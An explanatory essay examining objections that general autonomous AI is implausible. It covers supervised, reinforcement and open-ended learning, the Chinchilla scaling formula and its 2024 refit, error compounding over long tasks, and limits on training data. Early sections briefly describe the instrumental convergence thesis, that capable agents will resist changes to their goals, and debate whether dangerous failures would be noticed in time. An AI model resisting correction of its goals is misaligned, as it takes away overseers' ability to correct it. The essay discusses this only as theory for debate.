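# Objections that general autonomous AI is implausible: plateaus in supervised learning and limits of reinforcement learning

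## The argument for superintelligence and the objection by learning method

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that is far better than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Most people who argue that someone will build it expect general autonomous AI to come first, meaning a system that can pursue long tasks in most fields of human work without step-by-step human direction. Engineers today give AI systems their abilities mainly by training them, so these people assume that some training method can produce such a system. Critics deny this. They argue that learning from given answers levels off, that trial and error works only in narrow settings, and that systems that learn without a fixed task visibly break down.

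### The case for superintelligence

The argument is older than the methods in dispute. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers added the stages before and after, and the whole now runs roughly like this:

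1. Machines reach human level.
2. Once there, they improve further, until they are superintelligent.
3. The resulting systems act on their own, in pursuit of goals.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave two main reasons to expect machines to reach human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither reason depends on a particular training method. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

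In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human-level intelligence to a railway station that the train will probably rush straight through. Chalmers's argument for this relies on the idea of an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, then extending it produces AI above human level. This is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that reaches human level will be extendible. Some methods are not. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Past a certain point, making a brain emulation more faithful only reproduces the same brain. Machine learning seemed extendible to Chalmers because researchers can improve the algorithm and prolong the training. The objection by learning method amounts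 to denying that machine learning is extendible.

(From there to superintelligence the argument needs Good's loop, plus what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) disputes the loop on the ground that better prediction depends on better data.)

Proponents accept that a method can work well in demonstrations and then fail on larger problems. Bostrom gives the example of early theorem-proving programs that used exhaustive search. With one inference rule and five axioms, a program looking for a five-line proof has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations to try. For a fifty-line proof it has 5⁵⁰, about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is more than any computer could try. Proponents and critics disagree about whether today's training methods have a similar limitation.

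The step to systems that act on their own does not follow from the other two. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) summarises two theses usually used to support it. The orthogonality thesis holds that minds with almost any preferences are possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that, whatever their final goals, most capable agents will want resources and will resist changes to those goals. Both theses describe agents that already have goals, so they don't explain why a trained system would have any. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists the usual reasons to expect goals: goal-directed behaviour is worth money, training may produce it unintentionally, and a system that is slightly goal-directed may become more so.

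### The learning methods

*Supervised learning* is training a model to reproduce given answers. A pupil learns this way from flash cards by guessing each answer, turning the card over and correcting the guess. Given questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average penalty $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$, where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's guess and $\ell$ measures how wrong it is. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is also supervised learning. The question is a stretch of text and the answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers often call this variant self-supervised because the answers come from the text itself, not from human labelers.

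*Imitation* is supervised learning in which the answers are somebody's actions. An apprentice cook who copies each of the chef's movements is imitating. Critics suspect that an apprentice trained this way can't surpass the chef, because the training aims only at matching the chef's skill.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does not require correct answers to learn from. The learner tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a higher one. Formally, training raises the expected total reward $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Children learn to ride a bicycle this way. No one can tell them which muscles to tense, but staying upright is a clear enough score. The learner may discover actions that no teacher showed it. However, RL needs something to supply the score, and failed attempts must do little harm and use few resources.

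*Open-ended learning* has no fixed end point: the learner keeps finding new tasks or skills for itself. A child with a box of blocks, for example, might build a tower, then a bridge, then a town, without being asked. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) states the proponents' view in its title. In an early experiment, described for lay readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, researchers at the AI company DeepMind had agents work through many obstacle courses and similar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agents later used decent strategies the first time they played hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag. The researchers had built the world, though, so the agents are only partly comparable to the child.

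### The objection as an argument by cases

With those definitions the objection can go into premises:

1. A general autonomous AI would have to come from supervised learning (imitation included), RL or open-ended learning.
2. Supervised learning levels off before it gets there.
3. RL works only in narrow settings, where a clear score exists.
4. Open-ended learners break down, and do so visibly.
5. So no known route leads to general autonomous AI.

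Each claim about a learning method has some support. In the forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, the author sees the problem in self-supervised learning itself and thinks that clever adjustments to the formula will not help. On RL, *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a benchmark for algorithms that had to learn with little human intervention, such as someone resetting the scene after each attempt. Existing algorithms generally did badly, and exploration, already hard in the usual setting, became much harder. These results are real evidence about the algorithms of 2021 but weaker evidence about RL itself. Proponents make this point too. The Deep Dish's *highlights from the comments on AI doom* collects replies from readers who objected when the blog's author stopped being an "AI doomer", and the first reply is that researchers have barely scratched the surface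 of RL.

The claim that open-ended learners break down visibly combines two claims. Only the first, that they break down, bears on whether a route exists. The visibility of the breakdown matters only to someone who worries about what happens if a route does exist.

### Four conclusions that people confuse

Critics and their opponents often talk past each other because "it won't work" can mean at least four things.

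The objection by learning method would show that general autonomous AI is impossible only if its list of methods covered everything anyone could ever invent and each limit held in principle. That conclusion also conflicts with the argument from evolution, because anyone who grants that a physical process produced human intelligence must accept that at least one route to human level exists. Chalmers notes ways to resist this argument, such as claiming that evolution was enormously lucky, but they have nothing to do with learning methods.

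**It is impossible with current methods.** For this conclusion, the list only has to cover methods researchers already know how to use. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a catalogue of published arguments, defines current methods as techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". The argument by cases is designed to reach this conclusion, which requires every premise above and an assumption about mixtures of methods that the premises leave out. The conclusion doesn't rule out that researchers will find a new idea as soon as next year.

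**It will come more slowly than claimed.** This objection requires only diminishing returns to inputs, not a ceiling on ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that inputs grow about 1.5× a year from better hardware, 2.5× from higher spending and 3× from more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25×, which the report rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". If, for illustration, each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before, tenfold growth produces one step a year. If spending stops growing, the remaining 4.5× growth produces a step about every eighteen months. Ability keeps rising in both cases, but a forecaster who assumed that it grows in proportion to compute would greatly overestimate progress.

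The objection that **people will notice the failures in time** does not depend on the limits of supervised learning or RL. It assumes that dangerous faults will show up first in harmless forms, and that somebody will be looking for them and will act. This is a claim about safety, and it fits awkwardly with the "no known route" objection, because a system that nobody can build has no failures to notice. A critic can hold both, with one as a fallback if the other is wrong, but evidence for one does not support the other.

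### Who has held which part

AI Impacts sorts its arguments into those about the specifics of current methods and those that reason from the track record of comparable problems. The main source for the first group is *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to the catalogue's summary, he argues that deep learning needs a lot of data, transfers poorly from one task to another, does not separate causation from correlation, and has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure such as that of language. This comes close to the claim that supervised learning levels off. But Marcus also argues for hybrid models that add symbol manipulation, so his conclusion is about current methods and leaves other routes open.

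In his 2018 essays, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked which problems researchers must solve to reach human-level AI, and how close they are to solving them. His argument in the catalogue rests mostly on the track record. Physicists first detected gravitational waves 99 years after Einstein predicted them in 1916, and Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder and will take hundreds of years. This is an extreme form of the "slower" conclusion, and it doesn't depend on a theory of learning. The catalogue lists robot manipulation and open-ended question-answering among the tasks that had stayed unsolved for decades, but language models now do the latter routinely.

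AI Impacts says that it lists works whether or not their authors think current methods will fail. The list includes Chalmers himself, for his remark that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, although he thinks AI will eventually be possible. No entry is about open-ended learners or how visible their failures are.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of mainstream AI, takes another position. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, rejects generality as a goal. It argues that humans are not general either; Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards. It also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. The paper instead proposes AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans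 do, and recommends building it with self-supervised learning and world models (internal models that a system can use for planning). This proposal offers little reassurance to a reader worried about superintelligence. Nor does the theorem, because general autonomous AI as defined above only has to cope with most human work, which is a small and highly structured subset of all possible problems. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly attacks generality more thoroughly. He argues that any mind involves trade-offs, so no single one can beat specialised machines at everything. His argument does not depend on learning methods having limits.

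K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts much of the claim about RL, which he calls "powerful, yet bounded in scope", but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, comprehensive AI services, developers build many systems that each perform a bounded task. One of these services is developing new services, so AI speeds up AI research without any single agent rewriting itself. Together, the services approach superintelligent ability at every task, while agents remain one product among others. Drexler therefore accepts that AI could reach these abilities but disputes that this requires systems that act on their own. He warns that such services could make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent, so he does not present the model as safe by default.

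Few critics, then, hold all three claims about the methods, and none of these four does in the works discussed here. Some make even narrower claims. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* finds it implausible that more pretraining with a little RL from human ratings would produce a scheming system, and it explicitly excludes systems that developers train to be autonomous.

### Whether the form of the argument holds

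The objection argues by cases, so it works only if its list of learning methods is exhaustive. The list is roughly right for known methods, but it necessarily leaves out methods that nobody has invented yet. Genewein and colleagues treat a change of paradigm as one of four pathways beyond human level, alongside scaling, large collectives of AI agents and recursive improvement.

The bigger problem is that the argument considers each method alone, so its conclusion follows only if a combination of methods inherits the limits of its parts. Combinations don't always inherit those limits. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined imitation of human games with RL and search, and it played better than the people it had learned from. Drexler's services are a similar example for breadth, since narrow services can together cover a wide range of tasks.

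Critics cannot set aside combining learning methods as a special case. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, a sceptical summary, describes the standard industry argument as scale plus more efficient algorithms plus "unhobbling", which means getting more out of a pretrained model through techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and RL from human feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that current methods often fall between categories, because scoring, choosing tasks and building practice environments do not become autonomous at the same time. But it also concludes that removing human supervision does not guarantee that ability keeps growing.

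AlphaGo is weaker evidence against the objection than proponents sometimes suggest, because it surpassed its human examples only in Go, a game with fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Genewein and colleagues list more recent feats across a much wider range of tasks, including porting a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks and writing mathematical manuscripts in bulk, many with proofs in a form that software can verify. But a program can largely check those results too. A critic can therefore revise the objection to cover pretraining and RL together, arguing that pretraining supplies breadth up to some level and that RL exceeds that level only where results can be scored. The strength of this version depends on how capable the pretrained model is and how widely scoring can be applied, and the form of the argument settles neither question.

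## Why supervised learning levels off, and what the floor means

The claim that supervised learning levels off is easiest to examine in pretraining, where researchers have measured the levelling across a wide range of model sizes. They can forecast a language model's loss fairly well from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known formula includes a floor, a level of loss that no increase in size or text would get below. Critics infer that ability will level off along with the loss.

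### How training lowers the loss

At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text. For each batch of text, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction.

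A loss $L$ is easier to picture as $e^L$, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to about seven such tokens.

Models learn common patterns first because doing so lowers the average loss most. Grammar affects nearly every sentence, while the rules of an obscure card game affect very few, so learning those rules barely changes the average. This is an intuitive reason for the curve to flatten, but researchers have to find the curve's shape by experiment.

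### The Chinchilla formula

The formula came out of a practical question. With a fixed amount of computation, should a developer train a larger model or train on more text? To find out, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

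$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss due to limited size, since even a perfectly trained model with $N$ parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss due to training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both $N$ and $D$ grew without limit, called the asymptote or irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even for an ideal predictor.

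Their published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. To test their results they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text requires 100 times as much computation, because training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. The two shrinking terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation would bring it to only 1.75.

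How fast the loss approaches the floor depends on the exponents, which are not fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory suggests values around one half for simpler cases, and they urge researchers to seek models and training methods that raise them. With an exponent of one half, a tenfold increase in parameters or data would divide the corresponding term by 3.2, compared with about 2 for the published exponents.

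### How firm the floor is

Nobody has observed the floor. It is extrapolated from models whose loss is far above it, and its value is specific to one mixture of text and one way of splitting that text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that their data curved slightly at large compute budgets, so extrapolating from small models gave a somewhat different forecast than extrapolating from large ones.

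In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, checked the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The best-fitting constants for these runs were $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

The original constants were off for two reasons. The fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early, as the original team confirmed. The paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The published confidence intervals were suspiciously narrow from the start. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

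The two sets of constants give these losses:

| Parameters and text, relative to Chinchilla | Computation | Loss, original constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10× | 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 100× | 10,000× | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The refit puts the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for a model ten times Chinchilla's size, which looked like an ordinary next step. If the refit is right, a loss that low would match or beat a perfect predictor's.

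The amount of computation needed to approach the floor is just as uncertain. To get within 0.01 of it, a developer would need about 2.5 billion times Chinchilla's computation under the original constants and about five million times under the refit. Either way, developers would probably find further training too expensive long before they reached the floor. The flattening curve is therefore better evidence of slower progress than of a fixed limit on what pretraining can do.

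Later work has mostly upheld Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the advice robust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the usual rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, but warns that it only minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

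The exact shape of the curve is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival to Chinchilla's formula in which the effects of model size and amount of text interact instead of adding up. On one dataset, both formulas explain more than 99% of the variation in loss, but for models larger than those used in the fit, the prediction error is 1.48 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.47 for the rival. At the farthest extrapolation, their errors are nearly equal, at 2.46 and 2.32, and a modified version of Chinchilla's formula has a lower error than both, at 0.79.

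Statisticians call this problem the Rashomon effect, in which quite different formulas fit the same data about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) is about this effect and cites work from the same year on systematic biases in one of the three estimation methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Estimates of the floor's height are especially vulnerable to the effect, because the floor lies beyond every run that anyone could use to choose between the formulas.

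### From flat loss to flat ability

If the floor is real and ability depends smoothly on the loss, then ability approaches a fixed level as the loss approaches $E$. In that case the critic is right that there is a ceiling, but we can't tell from the formula how high it is.

One way to estimate the height of the floor is to ask what a model that reached it could do. Chinchilla's training text was roughly 45% web pages and 30% books, and the rest was more web text, news, computer code and Wikipedia. At the floor, a model would predict all of this as well as anything could from the preceding words. A chemist can read a melting point off an instrument, but the model would have to work it out from the description of the compound, as accurately as that description allows. It would have to do the same for legal judgments, program outputs and the next move in a chess game. Nobody can do this across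 so many subjects, so a model at the floor would be far better than people at predicting text. It doesn't follow that the model would do better work than the people it predicts, which is a separate dispute.

The floor is also an average over very different tokens. Only one continuation of "17 × 24 =" is correct, so an ideal predictor's loss there would be essentially zero. Irreducible loss comes from text like "My neighbour's name is", which has thousands of reasonable continuations, so even an ideal predictor would usually give the actual name a low probability. A floor of 1.69 or 1.82 therefore doesn't set a minimum error rate for arithmetic or for any other task where the question determines the answer.

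For the same reason, a tiny change in the loss can hide a large change in ability. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, raising the model's probability of the right token from 1% to 99% in those cases lowers its average loss by less than 0.005.

Chinchilla and an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, show something similar with real models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about the same computation as Chinchilla. The published formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.99, only about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's score was higher than a group of competitive forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023, over a year later. The two models also differed in some other details of training, so the difference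 in loss may not account for the whole gain.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. A lower average loss evidently doesn't guarantee improvement at every skill. A critic can argue from this that useful ability might level off before the loss does.

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* uses chess to make this argument. A model trained to predict every recorded game learns how grandmasters play, but it also learns how weak players blunder and which openings were fashionable in the 1960s, because learning each of these lowers the loss. Game records take up several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish, including its rules for judging positions, takes up three or four megabytes. Most of what the records contain is therefore useless for winning. The author thinks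 the same is true of most data, and predicts that newer self-supervised models will barely improve at unfamiliar games as complex as chess, even while they improve on the usual benchmarks.

The prediction is useful because it is testable. One commenter defended the use of loss, arguing that it is much easier to measure than ability because small models score zero on many benchmarks. The author replied that games could start simple and get harder as the models improve. The claim about self-supervised learning has become harder to test, though, because developers now usually add RL after pretraining. If a current model did well at unfamiliar games, the author could credit the RL.

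### How small gains add up over long tasks

Suppose now that ability at each small step of a task really does flatten. The length of the tasks that a model can finish may still grow quickly, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Let a model get each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and let any mistake ruin the task. The chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. To find the length $H$ that the model completes with probability $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

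$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has about the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like a plateau, although the model can now complete tasks ten times as long.

When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had by then found that this length was doubling about every seven months for software tasks. Under the formula, two such doublings require accuracy to rise only from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%.

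LeCun used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that language models that generate one token at a time are doomed. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37%. The algebra is correct in both arguments, and their conclusions depend on whether the error rate keeps falling. If accuracy stopped improving at 99.9%, the length of task a model could complete half the time would stop growing at 693 steps, so the formula allows for a later plateau but doesn't rule one out.

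Sinha and colleagues then tested models on long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of these, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns.

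Larger models kept going considerably longer than small ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish. The evidence is limited, since the researchers had at most four sizes from any one model family and declined to fit a scaling law. Still, it counts against simply inferring from flat scores that larger models are no better, because a test of the first turn alone would have shown almost no difference between most of the models.

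The experiments also show that accuracy fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns, inserting wrong totals at a chosen rate. The more errors the record contained, the more likely a model was to make a new one at turn 100. Making the models larger did not eliminate this effect. Even very large models that were almost perfect after a clean record did worse after a faulty one.

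Step-by-step reasoning learned through RL fixed the problem. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may weaken the habit of continuing a text in the same vein, or that the models were less affected because the record left out their earlier reasoning. The result supports both sides of the larger argument, because prediction training left a weakness that scale did not remove but another learning method did.

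Another test measured how many numbers the models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without step-by-step reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the runner-up, managed 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%.

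Real tasks differ from the formula in ways that can raise or lower the number of steps a model can manage. Mistakes can often be repaired, as when a programmer fixes code that fails a test. If a model gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the formula gives 693 steps instead of 69. But a model that has made one mistake may be less able to recover. This matters a great deal in work that allows repair, whereas the running-total task is scored as a failure after a single mistake, however the model does afterwards.

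A critic's best reply is probably that steps differ in difficulty. If a project has 500 routine steps and one that requires an idea the model cannot produce, better accuracy on the routine steps won't finish it. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They refute the inference that small gains on short tests mean small gains in what a model can complete.

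### Whether improvement stops when the tasks run out

So far the text or the task has been fixed. In 2023, two LessWrong commenters argued about what happens when it can change, in the comments on *Full Transcript*, from Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast. They were discussing an AI that can write its own successor, and they had both RL and supervised learning in mind. With either method, once a model does as well as possible on its training tasks, those tasks give it no further signal to improve.

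The sceptical commenter compared self-improvement to an amplifier fed with its own output, whose voltage rises only until it reaches that of the power supply. People would write the tasks, and a program would grade them. People's limited understanding would restrict both the tasks and the grading, so the model would stop improving once it had mastered them. Computing power and access to robots would also limit improvement.

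The other commenter agreed that improvement must end somewhere but saw no reason for it to end there. When human engineers find that a model has mastered a benchmark, they write a harder one. An AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher could do this too, much as mathematicians set themselves new problems. Tasks that people write may also allow performance far better than their own. People invented chess and Go, and programs now play both much better than any person.

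The sceptic replied that such a system would not invent new tasks, because it would be a tool that answers one request and then stops. His opponent pointed out that its owners could request new tasks. The sceptic's own plan also included adding tasks whenever a robot met an obstacle missing from its simulator. He eventually granted that all his barriers were "soft" and that intelligence could gradually overcome them.

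The reply succeeds on this point. A minimum on one set of tasks applies only to that set, just as $E$ applies only to one body of text, and new tasks bring a new minimum. But the reply leaves open whether any human or machine could reliably grade harder tasks that, unlike chess and Go, have no undisputed winner.

The sceptic also expected training on a broad set of human-written tasks to produce what he called a "low superintelligence", somewhat smarter than people but not overwhelmingly so. This concession undermines the objection based on learning methods, because his limit would apply only after general autonomous AI existed.

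## How much data learning needs, and whether it will run out

According to the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters without adding text soon stops helping. Factories can make more chips, but the supply of human-written text is limited, so some critics expect pretraining to stall when developers run out of it. Others think the amount of text models need suggests that they learn badly, since a person learns to talk, read and do a job from a tiny fraction of that amount.

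### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text people have made public and when developers will have trained on all of it. It first estimated 2024 for high-quality text. A 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

For the revision, the researchers multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, by the average amount of text on a page. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this gave 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is junk. Filtering experiments suggest that developers can use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. A model can also train on good text more than once, which the researchers count as multiplying the stock by three to five. Taking the middle of both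 ranges leaves about 100 trillion distinct tokens, equivalent to about 400 trillion when repeated training is counted. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives 300 trillion in its summary, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, even if the stock of text were ten times the estimate, it would last only about two and a half years longer. Villalobos and colleagues think that closed social networks and private messages hold about a quadrillion tokens each, and that using them would add about a year and a half but gravely violate privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

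The projected date for running out of good text moved from 2024 to 2028 because of two findings. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train better models than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Models can also train on the same text more than once, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The usable stock of text therefore depends partly on technique, and a forecast that assumes techniques won't change will tend to predict too early a date.

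By October 2026 the forecast period has begun, but developers don't seem to have used up the stock. Meta reports training Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reports 36 trillion for Qwen3. If the largest datasets are still around that size and keep growing 2.4-fold a year, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over two years, close to the 2028 median. Another Epoch AI page puts the growth of language datasets at 3.7-fold a year, which would shorten that to about a year and a half. This only weakly confirms the forecast, because the companies with the strongest models keep their figures secret.

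Elon Musk has nevertheless claimed that AI companies have already exhausted human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects this description, and the estimates for public text as a whole support OpenMined's view. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mentions acute scarcity in languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine.

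### Getting more out of the same text

If text runs out before computing power does, developers can train on the same text again. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to test how well this works. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

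Later passes are worth less. In the formula that the researchers fitted, $U$ distinct tokens that a model reads once and then repeats $R$ times are worth

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

fresh tokens, where $R^{*}$ is about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much fresh text as one pass, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

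Training on the same text too many times makes a model memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for a remedy using only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation. With standard settings, loss rose again after too many passes through the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual value, but with this change larger models did better again.

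The researchers got better results with ensembles, training several models independently and averaging their predictions. Each model may learn different patterns from the same text. The saving in the table is the amount of text the standard recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, divided by the 200 million tokens the models had.

| Recipe | Best loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, with the best number of passes and model size | 3.75 | 1× |
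| Heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Heavy weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The lower two rows are extrapolations to models of unlimited size and, for ensembles, to an unlimited number of models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on the output of eight others kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

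In a test closer to commercial practice, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The paper counts this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the model with more text used settings from earlier work. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The main experiments also used at most 1.6 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Qwen3's training text. If the fitted curves hold, the reduction will persist at larger scales, but nobody has checked this at commercial scale.

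Smaller savings are also possible. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added training on text with random parts hidden, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in the later stage of training on long worked solutions, many passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set for the same amount of computation.

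A shortage of public text therefore looks more likely to make progress increasingly expensive than to stop it. Developers can use more computation to make up for having perhaps five or ten times too little text, and they can train on text that models generate, which works best where a program can check it. These methods only postpone the problem, because in the estimates that Kim and colleagues cite, web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

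### How much a person needs

A larger supply of data would not answer the objection that machines need too much of it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes this objection at length in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much, and a million times as much at 200 trillion tokens.

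Patel sees the same disproportion after pretraining. He writes that for each skill, developers need at least hundreds of experts to produce example answers, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. During RL, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. Patel thinks AI has improved mainly because companies have collected more and better data, and that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from each example.

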